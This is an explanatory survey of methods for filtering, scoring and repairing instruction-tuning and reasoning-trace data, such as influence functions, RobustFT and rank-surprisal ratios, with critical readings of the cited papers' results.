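Most automatic quality filters do no better than random selection on short-response instruction data when the pool holds hundreds of thousands or millions of examples. Wrong responses can still do great harm, because a short response has no sound reasoning steps that the model could learn from despite the wrong answer. Fine-tuning on data in which 30% of the responses are wrong can leave a model less accurate than it was before.

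### Finding flaws without an answer key

A response can be false (for example, naming Sydney as the capital of Australia), empty, or an answer to a different question. Labels can be inconsistent, as when two annotators mark near-identical film reviews "positive" and "neutral". Some datasets place a short explanation, called a rationale, before the answer, and it may only restate the question.

A program can find empty responses. For the other flaws, many developers ask a language model to rate each example and keep those above some score. Developers can also have models answer the instruction themselves and distrust any response that differs from theirs. Or they can track the loss during training, since models tend to learn clean examples before they memorise wrong ones. With either of these last two methods, a hard question with a right answer can look just like an easy question with a wrong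 one.

Ratings also contain errors. If 1,000 of 10,000 examples are flawed, and the rating model rejects 80% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones, the filter removes 800 flawed examples and 900 sound ones. This cuts the share of flawed examples from 10% to 2.4%, but more than half of the removed examples are sound.

*Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (2024) describes a method for correcting the ratings. The method estimates how often an example that deserves one score receives another, and uses this to estimate how many ratings to change. It then changes the ratings that differ most from those of similar examples. This assumes that similar examples deserve similar scores, but a right and a wrong answer to the same question may differ by one word.

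### Early claims for small, clean datasets

Interest in heavy filtering grew in 2023. In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples carefully chosen by hand. According to *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people preferred this model to models trained on noisier datasets ten times larger. *AlpaGasus*, also from 2023, automated the selection by having ChatGPT rate every example and keeping those rated above a threshold.

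Many automatic methods followed. Researchers typically tested them by choosing about 10,000 examples from a pool of 100,000 to 200,000, often drawn from a single source. Developers of widely used models train on far more data from many sources, so it was unclear whether the results would apply to those models.

### Tests on larger pools

In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested six selection methods on two larger pools. OpenHermes 2.5 has over a million examples, mostly machine-written, and WildChat supplied about 440,000 English conversations between people and ChatGPT. Each method picked 10,000 examples, and the researchers also drew 10,000 at random five times. The table shows how many points each student's average score over several tests was above or below the mean for the five random draws.

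| Examples chosen | OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | OpenHermes, Llama-3-8B | WildChat, Qwen2-7B | WildChat, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimated influence (LESS) | −2.6 | −2.2 | −5.3 | +0.2 |
| Hardest instructions (IFD) | −3.0 | −4.3 | −1.7 | −0.3 |
| Highest rated by the model itself (SelectIT) | −0.1 | −1.2 | −0.4 | −2.2 |
| Highest loss | −4.1 | −5.4 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Least like those already chosen (DiverseEvol) | +1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1.3 |
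| Least repetitive (ZIP) | +0.7 | −0.1 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| All the data | +1.6 | +4.2 | +2.5 | +1.2 |

No method beat the average of the random draws by more than 1.5 points, and the draws differed from each other by up to 2.4 points. The losses were often larger than the gains. Some methods were also slow, with ZIP taking about a week to select 50,000 examples.

Xia and colleagues report that no method was significantly better than random selection, but their statistical test is weak evidence for this. It pools scores from benchmarks on which the student models get anywhere from about 30% to over 80%, so it could hardly detect a difference of 1 or 2 points. The five random draws are better evidence.

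They conclude that diversity matters more than quality. To test this, they grouped the OpenHermes examples into clusters by topic and wording, then applied the four quality-based methods within each cluster. Clustering improved the highest-loss method by 3 to 5 points and the others much less, but all eight results stayed below the random average. It seems to have undone only part of the harm the filters did.

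Favouring long examples within each cluster did better for the weaker model, Llama-3-8B, putting it 3.2 points above random selection on OpenHermes and 2.2 on WildChat. It made almost no difference to Qwen2-7B. Training on all the data beat training on a random 10,000 examples for both models on both datasets. This counts against the idea that a small set is enough, although training on all the data also gave the models many more updates.

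Ivison and colleagues compared several methods of choosing 326,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million collected for the Tülu 2 model. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each selection and averaged its scores on seven tests. A random draw balanced across the source datasets scored 47.5%. Only two methods beat it, RDS+ with 50.9% and another with 48.0%. Choosing the highest-loss examples gave 36.6%, and choosing the hardest instructions gave 35.7%.

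Both successful methods select examples that resemble a few sample questions from the tests. RDS+ does this by comparing the model's internal activations on each example with those on the sample questions. This measures relevance, so RDS+ may keep a false response if it is on the right subject. The gain from RDS+ is therefore weak evidence that removing flawed responses helps.

The choice of sample questions also matters a lot. When Ivison and colleagues replaced them with questions from Arena Hard, a chat benchmark outside their seven tests, RDS+ still scored 50.4%. But with Llama 3.1 8B and the Tülu 3 data, RDS+ scored 76.1% using samples that matched the tests and only 67.3% using Arena Hard questions. A balanced random draw scored 74.7%, so RDS+ led by 1.4 points at best, in a single run.

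Several methods did worse when selecting from a larger pool. When choosing 10,000 examples for one test at a time, the highest-loss method averaged 34.2% with a pool of 200,000 and 30.4% with the full pool. A likely reason is that the top-ranked examples in a larger pool are more extreme, and examples with extremely high loss are often garbled or odd.

An average score can also hide large changes in individual skills. Training on the 326,000 hardest instructions raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat responses, from 43.2% with balanced random data to 57.4%, but lowered the score on SQuAD, a reading test with short answers, from 87.9% to 17.0%. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) also found that different filters favour different skills.

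Newer studies still report gains from filtering. In one, student models trained on a selected 10% of the data beat those trained on all of it in nearly every evaluation. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports that training on 10,000 selected examples instead of the whole pool raised scores by 4.9 points for a Llama 3 student and 3.3 for a Qwen2.5 student. That pool was one of the noisier ones, and the method beat the best rival selection method by much less, about 1% to 3% of the score. *Neuron-Aware Data Selection In Instruction Tuning For Large Language Models* (2026) reports that keeping 50% of one dataset and 80% of another worked best.

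These results can be reconciled with the large-scale tests. Filtering has more room to help when a pool contains many bad examples, but it has more ways to discard useful data when the pool mixes many sources. *Rethinking Data Selection* also found that the best selection method changed from one dataset to another but stayed the same across models.

### Hard examples and mislabelled ones

Mistaking hard examples for mislabelled ones is one of the main ways filters lose useful data. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, try to tell the two apart by how each example changes the model. They use representation fine-tuning, which learns small adjustments to the model's internal activations and leaves its weights unchanged.

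Their method starts with a small set of examples that people have verified. It trains on these and finds the few directions in which the adjustments mostly point. Each new example then gets a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{length of the part of its adjustment outside those directions}}{\text{length of its whole adjustment}}$$

A score near 0 means the example pushes the model in a familiar direction, and a score near 1 means it pushes the model in an unfamiliar one. The hope is that a hard but sound example calls for the same kind of adjustment as other sound examples, while a mislabeled example calls for an unusual one.

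To test this, the researchers had a strong language model write wrong responses, including the short reasoning, for 25% of the training examples. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests of common-sense reasoning.

| Student | Random selection (%) | Highest loss (%) | LESS (%) | AIM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.9 | 50.6 | 51.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 38.8 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 47.4 |
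| Llama-3-8B | 62.6 | 61.7 | 61.5 | 67.3 |

(The paper reports an average of 64.1% for random selection with Llama-3-8B, but the eight individual scores average 62.6%.) AIM beat random selection by 5 to 9 points here and by 2 to 4 points on arithmetic. On arithmetic, it beat the better of the two older filters by less than 2 points.

These gains are much larger than those in the tests on big pools, probably because a quarter of the data was wrong and AIM could use a verified set. Choosing high-loss examples also beat random selection for two of the students, which is odd because it should favour wrong labels. Perhaps the wrong responses were fluent enough to have an ordinary loss.

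It is less clear that AIM can separate hard examples from mislabelled ones. Li, Zheng and colleagues measured how many of the selected examples were correct, but a filter that kept only easy examples would also score well on that measure. They would also need to count how many hard, correct examples AIM kept.

### Dropping tokens instead of examples

Even a good response contains text that teaches the student little, such as stock phrases it already knows. Pang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Token Cleaning*, keep the whole response as context but remove its least useful tokens from the loss. They first fine-tune a copy of the model on part of the data, then score each token by how much this copy improved on the original:

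$$\text{score} = \text{loss under the original model} - \text{loss under the fine-tuned copy}$$

If the copy raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.2 to 0.8, the token scores about 1.4, while raising the probability of "is" from 0.95 to 0.96 gives a score of about 0.01. The method keeps the highest-scoring 60% of tokens across the whole dataset, so it can drop every token of a poor response. In the version that usually worked best, the copy continues training on the cleaned data, one part at a time, and becomes the final model.

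With 50,000 examples, the method raised the average over seven tests from 49.9% to 53.0% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 56.7% to 59.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Mistral-7B gained less than a point. Keeping a random 60% of the tokens gave slightly lower scores than keeping them all, so the benefit came from which tokens the method kept.

However, for Llama-3.1-8B, all of the gain came from two of the seven tests. Scores rose by 12 points on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and by 5 points on TydiQA, which has questions in many languages. The average score on the other five tests did not change.

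The score also depends on the copy being better than the original. If the first part of the data repeats a false claim, the copy will learn it, and the tokens that state it will score highly. The method is therefore better suited to removing filler than errors. Pang and colleagues limited their pool to highly rated examples, so they did not test the method on badly flawed data.

### Repairing wrong responses

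Another option is to replace a wrong response. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *RobustFT* after making 30%, 50% or 70% of the training responses wrong. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on four of their five tests.

| Test | Before fine-tuning (%) | Noisy data, 30 / 50 / 70% wrong (%) | Repaired data, 30 / 50 / 70% wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.3 | 59.5 / 47.5 / 37.3 | 68.2 / 68.0 / 67.6 |
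| ARC (school science) | 82.7 | 70.7 / 61.7 / 47.5 | 84.9 / 84.7 / 84.1 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 72.0 | 66.4 / 36.7 / 32.8 | 75.8 / 75.6 / 75.0 |
| DROP (reading and numbers) | 87.2 | 85.3 / 78.6 / 66.4 | 90.3 / 88.5 / 87.9 |

The noisy data did far more damage than wrong-answer traces usually do in mathematics. On the fifth test, which covers financial news, fine-tuning on data with 30% noise still raised accuracy from 75.5% to 79.7%. The model had more to learn from the sound examples on this test.

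RobustFT repairs the data in four steps:

1. **Check for agreement.** The model answers each question directly and again after reasoning and reflecting. If both answers match the stored response, the example counts as clean.
2. **Write a new answer.** For every other example, the model answers again after seeing similar clean examples.
3. **Review.** The model compares this answer with its earlier reasoned one and settles on a final response.
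4. **Keep the most confident half.** The method drops the repaired examples for which the model gave its new answers the lowest probabilities.

Without the agreement check, fine-tuning did not improve accuracy on MMLU with 30% noise, which stayed at 65.3%. Asking the model to pick out good examples by itself gave 59.1%, about the same as using all the noisy data.

Training on the repaired data raised the model's original MMLU score by only 2 to 3 points. A small gain is expected because the clean set consists of questions the model already answers correctly, and the new responses are its own. This also explains why accuracy hardly falls between 30% and 70% noise.

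Luo and colleagues did not train a student on the clean set alone, so their experiments can't show whether repairing the other examples is better than deleting them. They also don't report a score for fine-tuning on data without added errors, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy the repair recovered.

### When adding a rationale hurts

Developers sometimes try to improve short-answer data by adding a rationale before each answer. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, tested this on 18 tasks with Llama-2-7B. For each task, GPT-3.5 wrote rationales for 20,000 examples, and the researchers kept only the rationales that led to the right answer. They trained one model on the answers with rationales and another on the answers alone.

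Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four mathematics tasks but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks overall. Those 11 included judging sentiment and recognising paraphrases, which may need little or no step-by-step reasoning. Rationales by stronger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini, still lowered accuracy on some tasks, so GPT-3.5's weaknesses were not the only cause.

The harder the task, the more rationales tended to help. Zhu and colleagues measured difficulty by the average length of the rationales that the untrained Llama model wrote, and fitted a line:

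$$\text{change in accuracy} = 0.0029 \times \text{length} - 0.5567$$

Here 0.01 is one percentage point, and the line crosses zero at a length of about 192, presumably in tokens. The exact figure probably applies only to this old model, but a developer can still test rationales by training on a small sample with and without them before adding them to a whole dataset.

In 12 of the 18 tasks, the student trained with rationales gave better estimates of how likely its answers were to be right. For some uses, that could be worth a small loss of accuracy.

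### Reasoning models trained on data without traces

Fine-tuning a model that already reasons at length can teach it to stop reasoning if the training responses contain no reasoning traces, even if every response is correct. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four such models on 2,674 chemistry questions, each with a short explanation and an answer but no separate reasoning trace.

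Reasoning models write their trace between an opening and a closing marker. When the data has no trace, the training software may leave the markers out or insert them with nothing between them. Training on empty markers teaches the model to end its reasoning as soon as it starts. To avoid this, the researchers inserted empty markers but excluded them from the loss, so that the model learned the answer without learning to skip the trace.

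The table gives results before fine-tuning, after ordinary fine-tuning in each model's default format, and after fine-tuning with the empty markers masked. A trace is valid if it is complete and not empty.

| Model | Chemistry, valid traces (%) | Chemistry, accuracy (%) | GSM8K, valid traces (%) | GSM8K, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73 / 0 / 81 | 29 / 54 / 43 | 98 / 60 / 100 | 95 / 80 / 97 |
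| Llama-R1-8B | 57 / 0 / 62 | 32 / 55 / 42 | 94 / 59 / 100 | 86 / 70 / 72 |
| Nemotron-7B | 73 / 0 / 75 | 34 / 54 / 44 | 100 / 99 / 100 | 95 / 92 / 95 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 84 / 59 / 62 | 24 / 20 / 21 | 100 / 45 / 69 | 97 / 41 / 65 |

Three of the models stopped reasoning about chemistry, and their chemistry accuracy rose by about 20 points. But two of those three lost about 16 points on GSM8K, a decline that a developer who tested only chemistry would have missed.

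Twist and colleagues suggest that the models could still reason but did so less often. Their figures for Qwen3-8B suggest, more specifically, that most of the lost accuracy came from unfinished reasoning. After ordinary fine-tuning, 22% of its GSM8K responses had an empty trace and 18% had a trace that broke off. If none of the responses with broken-off traces were correct, about nine in ten of those with empty traces must have been, so skipping the trace lowered accuracy only slightly on these easy problems.

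Olmo-3-7B's losses also came from traces that broke off. On GSM8K, this usually happened because the model ended its response before closing the trace, and rarely because it ran out of tokens. The researchers could not explain why it stopped early.

Masking restored GSM8K accuracy for Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, but only partly restored it for Olmo-3-7B and had little effect for Llama-R1-8B. The three models that had learned the chemistry task also scored 9 to 13 points lower on it with masking than without. A developer who needs only short chemistry answers might reasonably prefer a model trained without masking, even though it no longer reasons.

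The default format did not always keep the most traces valid. Qwen3-8B kept valid traces in 96% of its GSM8K responses without the markers, compared with 60% in its default format. Llama-R1-8B did better with empty markers. All of its GSM8K traces remained valid, though its accuracy stayed at 70%.

The researchers also tried filling the gap with traces written by GPT-5-mini. Nearly all traces from Qwen3-8B and Llama-R1-8B stayed valid, and Qwen3-8B scored 51% on chemistry. Olmo-3-7B got worse, with valid traces in only 22% of its GSM8K responses. GPT-5-mini was given the answer before it wrote each trace, as with the answer-conditioned traces that harmed student models in Lee and colleagues' experiments. That may have limited the benefit, although Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K did not fall.

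## Methods that score each sample automatically

Most of the filters described so far look for one particular flaw, such as a wrong answer or a loop. Other methods instead score each trace by estimating how much a student model would gain from it, and keep the traces with the best scores.

Filtering by automatic scores can raise a student model's accuracy by several points. It mostly removes easy questions or traces whose style suits the student badly, and the gain apparently doesn't come from removing mistakes. In a test with eleven teacher models, the traces with the best scores had wrong answers about as often as the average trace.

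### Influence functions

To find out what one trace contributes, a developer could train the student with and without it and compare the results. Doing this for every trace would take thousands of training runs. An influence function estimates the answer from a single trained model:

$$\text{influence}(d) = -\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(d, \theta)$$

Here θ stands for the trained student's parameters and *d* for one training sample. The terms are easiest to read from right to left:

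- **∇L(d, θ), the sample gradient,** gives the change in the loss on *d* as each parameter increases. Training on *d* pushes the parameters the opposite way.
- **H⁻¹, the inverse Hessian,** turns that push into an actual movement. The Hessian *H* describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, the rest of the data holds the parameters in place and one sample can hardly move them.
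- **∇f(θ), the test-loss gradient,** gives the change in the loss on the test questions as each parameter increases.

The product is the change in test loss for each unit of extra weight on *d*, so a negative influence means that the sample helps. Here is an invented model with two parameters and two samples:

| | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Test-loss gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Curvature of the training loss | 4 | 0.5 |
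| Gradient of sample A | 2 | 0.5 |
| Gradient of sample B | 2 | −0.5 |

Dividing A's gradient by the curvature gives 0.5 and 1. Multiplying these by the matching components of the test-loss gradient and adding the products gives 1.5, so A's influence is −1.5. For B, the divided values are 0.5 and −1 and the influence is +0.5, which means that B is harmful while A is helpful. Without the Hessian, B would also look helpful, because its gradient is larger for the first parameter and the calculation would ignore how little that parameter moves. In a training set of 1,000 samples, adding a second copy of A would lower the test loss by about 0.0015, and deleting B would lower it by about 0.0005.

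A model with 8 billion parameters has a Hessian with 64 billion billion entries, which no computer can store. A common approximation called EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 14,336 outputs, this reduces 3.4 quadrillion entries to about 220 million.

Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, used EK-FAC and left out the attention layers to reduce computation further. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on LIMO, a small, carefully chosen set of mathematics solutions. They then identified which MATH-500 questions the model had newly learned to solve and which it now got wrong, and estimated each training sample's influence on the model's responses to both groups. Their best filter removed the 10% of samples that least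 supported the new right answers and most encouraged the new wrong ones.

| Training data | GSM8K (%) | OlympiadBench (%) | AMC 2023 (%) | GPQA, science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 59.6 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 29.7 |
| All of LIMO | 77.2 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 12.0 |
| Random 90% | 78.4 | 8.7 | 10.9 | 15.1 |
| 90% chosen by influence | 81.1 | 8.8 | 11.6 | 16.5 |

The influence-filtered data scored highest of the three training sets on all four tests, but luck may account for some of its lead. Deleting a random tenth of the data raised scores by 1.2 to 3.1 points, for no obvious reason. The influence filter's lead over random selection was no larger, at 0.2 to 2.7 points, and each figure comes from a single training run.

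The choice of samples did not carry over to another family of models. When Humane and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on the samples chosen with Llama, random selection did at least as well on four of five tests. This is unsurprising, since every term in the formula depends on the parameters of one model. A developer would probably have to repeat the calculation for each new student model.

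The score also doesn't indicate why a sample was kept or removed. LIMO's samples had already been carefully selected, so the ones the filter removed were probably unhelpful to this student model more often than they were wrong.

### Average log-probability and the length of steps

Another score, which takes much less compute, measures how likely the student would be to write the trace itself. It is the average of log *p* over the trace's tokens, where *p* is the probability that the student gives each token. An average near 0 means that the text is familiar to the student. This approach is consistent with Chandra and colleagues' finding that students learn more easily from text close to their own.

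Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, found that this average depends heavily on the length of a trace's steps. The first token of a step is hard to predict because the reasoning could go in many directions. Traces with short steps contain proportionally more first tokens, which lowers their average.

Suppose that every first token in two traces has a log-probability of −6 and every other token −0.3. With steps of 10 tokens the average is

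$$\frac{-6 + 9 \times (-0.3)}{10} = -0.87$$

With 60-token steps, it is about −0.40. The filter would choose the second trace, although the student predicts both equally well except where the steps begin.

Real steps show the same pattern. The eight-token step "But again, only some cases are covered" averages −2.15, and its first token alone has −6.69. A 67-token step averages −0.41. The first token explains only part of this difference. Without it, the short step would still average −1.51, because its next two tokens are also hard to predict.

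Wang and colleagues propose two corrections. One leaves the first token of every step out of the average. The other uses a linear regression to estimate how much the share of first tokens affects the average and subtracts that effect, which keeps any useful information the first tokens carry.

To test the scores, the researchers had four teacher models write five traces each for every one of 800 mathematics problems, then used each score to pick five of the 20 traces per problem. The table averages the students' accuracy over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. The "local" score is an older variant in which the student sees only the question and the few steps before the one being scored.

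| Traces chosen | Qwen3-4B-Base (%) | Qwen3-8B-Base (%) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct (%) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average log-probability | 31.3 | 41.0 | 59.1 | 30.8 |
| Highest local score | 36.4 | 43.6 | 60.4 | 31.7 |
| Highest, first tokens left out | 43.6 | 51.9 | 68.3 | 41.7 |
| Highest, corrected by regression | 46.3 | 54.2 | 70.9 | 44.8 |
| Lowest, corrected by regression | 43.6 | 50.2 | 65.9 | 42.5 |

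The regression raised accuracy by 12 to 15 points over the plain average. But it is doubtful that the corrected score is a good measure of how useful a trace is, because choosing the traces with the *lowest* corrected scores (last row) also beat both uncorrected methods by at least 5 points. Choosing the highest scores instead of the lowest changed accuracy by only 2 to 5 points.

So most of the improvement seems to come from no longer selecting for long steps. Wang and colleagues report that selecting with the uncorrected scores took too many traces from a single teacher, while selecting with the corrected scores gave a more even mix. Choosing five of the 20 traces at random would also give a fairly even mix and might work nearly as well, but the main comparison does not include a random selection.

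In practice, filtering by the plain average removes traces with short steps, including most of those from some teacher models. The average doesn't distinguish correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning, so a fluent mistake scores well.

### Loss on the first tokens

Scoring whole traces is slow when they run to tens of thousands of tokens. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores only the beginning of each trace, in two stages.

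The first stage finds easy questions by measuring the student model's loss on the first 100 tokens of each reasoning trace. Reasoning models usually start by restating the problem, which took an average of 95 tokens in the researchers' medical data. The loss should be higher for hard problems, because the teacher has to pick out what matters and its restatement is less predictable. This difference is weak in the original student model, so Jin and colleagues add random noise to its weights until the loss on these tokens is two to three times as high, which makes the loss track difficulty better. They then split the examples from each source of questions into a low-loss and a high-loss group and discard the low-loss group.

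The second stage uses 1,000 tokens to find traces that would teach the same thing. The researchers make several copies of the model, each with its weights moved further in the direction that fine-tuning changes them, and record each trace's loss under every copy. Traces with similar losses across the copies should affect the student in similar ways, so the researchers group these traces together. They then take the four from each group whose loss rises most between the first copy and the last.

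A theorem supports the grouping by limiting how much the gradients of two such traces can differ along the fine-tuning direction. But the limit is loose, allowing a difference of about 0.7 times the largest possible gradient even for traces with identical losses, so the case for the method depends on its results.

Jin and colleagues used it to pick 1,000 of 23,493 medical questions with traces by DeepSeek-R1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on these, averaged 57.7% over ten medical tests, 1.1 points above the best rival method. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the lead was 1.7 points. Removing the parts of the method one after another lowered Qwen's score to 54.1%. Of that drop, 0.9 points came from no longer filtering out easy questions, and 2.4 came from no longer choosing varied traces whose loss rises steeply.

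The method also processed 91% fewer tokens than competing methods on a mathematics dataset, and about a third as many on the medical one. These savings apply only to scoring. The method also needs an already fine-tuned model to find the fine-tuning direction, and in the main medical experiment the researchers trained that model on all the data they were choosing from. Using a model with much less training led to worse selections.

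Both datasets already excluded traces with wrong answers, so the experiments show that the method removes easy and redundant material, but not whether it would remove errors. On unfiltered data it might even select errors, since Jin and colleagues expect the examples with steeply rising losses to include ambiguous questions and ones that contradict ordinary logic.

Their later paper, *From Weeks to Hours* (2026), scores each example before the teacher has finished writing it. The teacher writes 100 tokens for every question, and the method drops the easy ones. The teacher then writes up to 1,000 tokens for each remaining question and completes the traces only for the examples the method chooses. Suppose there are 100,000 questions and a full trace takes 10,000 tokens. Writing every trace in full would take a billion tokens. If half the questions remain after the first stage and 5,000 after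 the second, the new procedure takes about 100 million.

The method, called SFTProbe, also avoids the long training run. It finds the important directions through a brief round of LoRA training on a few complete traces, then moves the model along each one until the curvature of the loss changes. In mathematics, 5,000 examples made this way matched a heavily filtered set of 89,000, and 7,500 beat it by 2.5%. However, the score is computed before the answer exists, so it cannot detect a wrong answer, and a developer who wants only correct answers still has to check the finished traces.

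### Attention heads

*AIR*, by Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), looks inside the model instead. A language model contains many attention heads, components that each draw information from earlier tokens. Some of them, known as retrieval heads, specialise in copying words from earlier in the text. The method switches off the copying in the strongest of these, typically the top 5%, and measures how much worse the weakened model predicts each trace:

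$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{loss of the weakened model} - \text{loss of the normal model}}{\text{loss of the normal model}}$$

If the loss rises from 0.40 to 0.50, the score is 0.25. A developer can keep the traces with the highest scores, or give more weight in training to the steps with the largest increases. Liu and colleagues report that this works better than simple rules, such as choosing the longest traces, and about as well as selection by hand.

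Filtering by this score removes traces that make little use of earlier text. Using earlier text may be a good sign of connected reasoning, but a trace that keeps restating the question also uses earlier text, by copying it, so the score could favour some kinds of overthinking.

*CircuitSeer* (2025), another method based on attention heads, uses only the question, so it can select for difficulty but cannot detect a flawed trace. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base averaged 64.5% over nine mathematics tests when trained on the 10% of examples the method selected, compared with 63.1% when trained on all the data. Llama-3.2-3B scored much lower with the selected 10% than with all the data, at 12.7% compared with 25.6%.

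### When a higher quality score means a worse student

Many developers rate traces with a reward model, assuming that higher-rated solutions teach better. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, tested this on about 34,000 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved at least once in eight attempts. They compared four sets of solutions to these problems: the model's own traces that reached the right answer, the solutions that came with the dataset, the model's traces after GPT-5.2 repaired them, and solutions that GPT-5.2 wrote from scratch.

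They also had two models repair the traces while imitating the student's loose style. The table shows each set's average reward score and its perplexity, which is lower for text more familiar to the student. The last two columns give the student's average accuracy on five tests after each of two kinds of training.

| Training traces | Reward score | Perplexity | Accuracy with DFT (%) | Accuracy with SFT (%) |
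|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-5.2 | 1.88 | 2.69 | 30.0 | 23.3 |
| Dataset's own solutions | 1.78 | 1.89 | 31.3 | 16.7 |
| Student's, repaired by GPT-5.2 | 1.70 | 1.85 | 34.1 | 19.6 |
| Student's own | 1.47 | 1.52 | 37.1 | 22.7 |
| Repaired in the student's style by GPT-5.2 | 1.81 | 1.78 | 38.2 | – |
| Repaired in the student's style by a Qwen model | 1.37 | 1.46 | 39.1 | – |

In the first four rows, accuracy with DFT rises as the reward score falls. Qian and colleagues call this the Quality-Utility Paradox. They argue that GPT-5.2 corrects the reasoning but also compresses it into dense notation, so the student has to use its training to imitate an unfamiliar style.

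One problem shows what the repairs changed. It asks for Anna's age, given that Kati is in high school and that, at some point in the past, Anna was as old as Kati will be in two years. Three years from now, Anna will be four times as old as Kati was at that past point. The student drops a 2 from its equation, tries 13, 14 and 15 for Kati's age, and gets a whole number at 16, which makes Anna 25. GPT-5.2 restores the 2 and replaces the trial and error with one line of algebra, which makes Kati 15 and Anna still 25. A filter that checks the final answer would pass both versions, and a reward model may well prefer the repaired one, but the original shows the student a method it can already carry out.

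The paradox depends on the training method, which weakens the case for it. DFT (dynamic fine-tuning) multiplies each token's loss by the probability the student assigns it. A token with a probability of 0.01 gets a hundredth of its usual weight, so the student learns very little from unfamiliar text. This puts GPT-5.2's traces at a disadvantage. With ordinary SFT, the 1.5-billion-parameter student did slightly better when trained on GPT-5.2's traces than on its own. Training on the student's own traces gave better results for all four student models with DFT, but for only two with SFT.

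The fifth row also fits the paradox poorly, because its traces have the second-highest reward score in the table and still beat the student's own. Their perplexity is close to that of the ordinary repairs, yet accuracy is 4 points higher, so familiarity as measured by perplexity doesn't fully explain the results either.

Reward models also differ in which traces they score highest. Qian and colleagues tried three, which ranked the solutions GPT-5.2 wrote from scratch first, third and fifth out of six. All three ranked the student's own traces fifth or sixth. A developer who pools traces from several sources and keeps those with the highest rewards would therefore discard mainly the student's own. The experiment does not test whether reward scores are useful for choosing among traces by a single teacher.

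### Fit between trace and student

If polished traces can be too unfamiliar to a student and its own traces teach it little, the best traces should lie somewhere in between. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, propose a score for this, the rank-surprisal ratio. A token's surprisal is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gives it, and this is also the amount the token adds to the training loss. Its rank is its position when the student orders all possible next tokens from most to least likely.

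$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{sum of the tokens' ranks, each capped at 100}}{\text{sum of the tokens' surprisals}}$$

A low ratio is best. Three invented tokens show why:

| Token | Probability | Rank | Surprisal | Rank ÷ surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 19.5 |
| Unexpected but plausible | 0.10 | 2 | 2.30 | 0.9 |
| Foreign | 0.001 | 80 | 6.91 | 11.6 |

The student would learn most from the second token, which it ranks among its top options but would seldom choose. A trace gets a high ratio if it consists mostly of tokens the student easily predicts, or if it is full of tokens the student ranks low. For example, in one trace by gpt-oss-20b, the student Qwen2.5-7B ranks the tokens of the terse phrase "Check no extra trick" 153rd, 504th, 18th and 1,414th.

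Yang and colleagues had eleven teacher models solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five student models on each teacher's traces. They then used rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ordering, to measure how well various scores predicted which teachers' data worked best. The new ratio reached 0.86 on average, compared with 0.52 for a language model's quality rating, 0.49 for average surprisal and 0.33 for the share of right answers. Influence functions reached only 0.11, because the correlation was positive for some students and negative for others. With a cap of 50, the new ratio's correlation falls to 0.70.

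For each problem, they then used the scores to choose one trace from 33 candidates, three from each teacher. The table shows accuracy averaged over four mathematics tests and all five students.

| Traces chosen | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 44.0 |
| Longest | 44.5 |
| Lowest surprisal | 45.1 |
| Highest quality rating by a language model | 48.5 |
| Lowest rank-surprisal ratio | 51.3 |
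| All by QwQ-32B, with no selection | 50.1 |

The ratio beat random selection by 7 points. Quality ratings also helped, which is another reason not to treat the paradox as a general rule. The ratio took about 1 GPU-hour for 5,000 traces, compared with 12 for the ratings and 32 for influence functions.

Most of the gain, however, comes from finding a good teacher. QwQ-32B generated between 45% and 77% of the chosen traces, and using it for every problem gave nearly the same accuracy. When Yang and colleagues repeated the selection without QwQ-32B and three other teachers, selecting by the ratio still beat random selection, but for both students they tested, using only the best remaining teacher worked slightly better than the selected mix. The ratio is therefore most useful for picking a teacher, and the researchers found that 200 traces from each teacher are enough for a good estimate.

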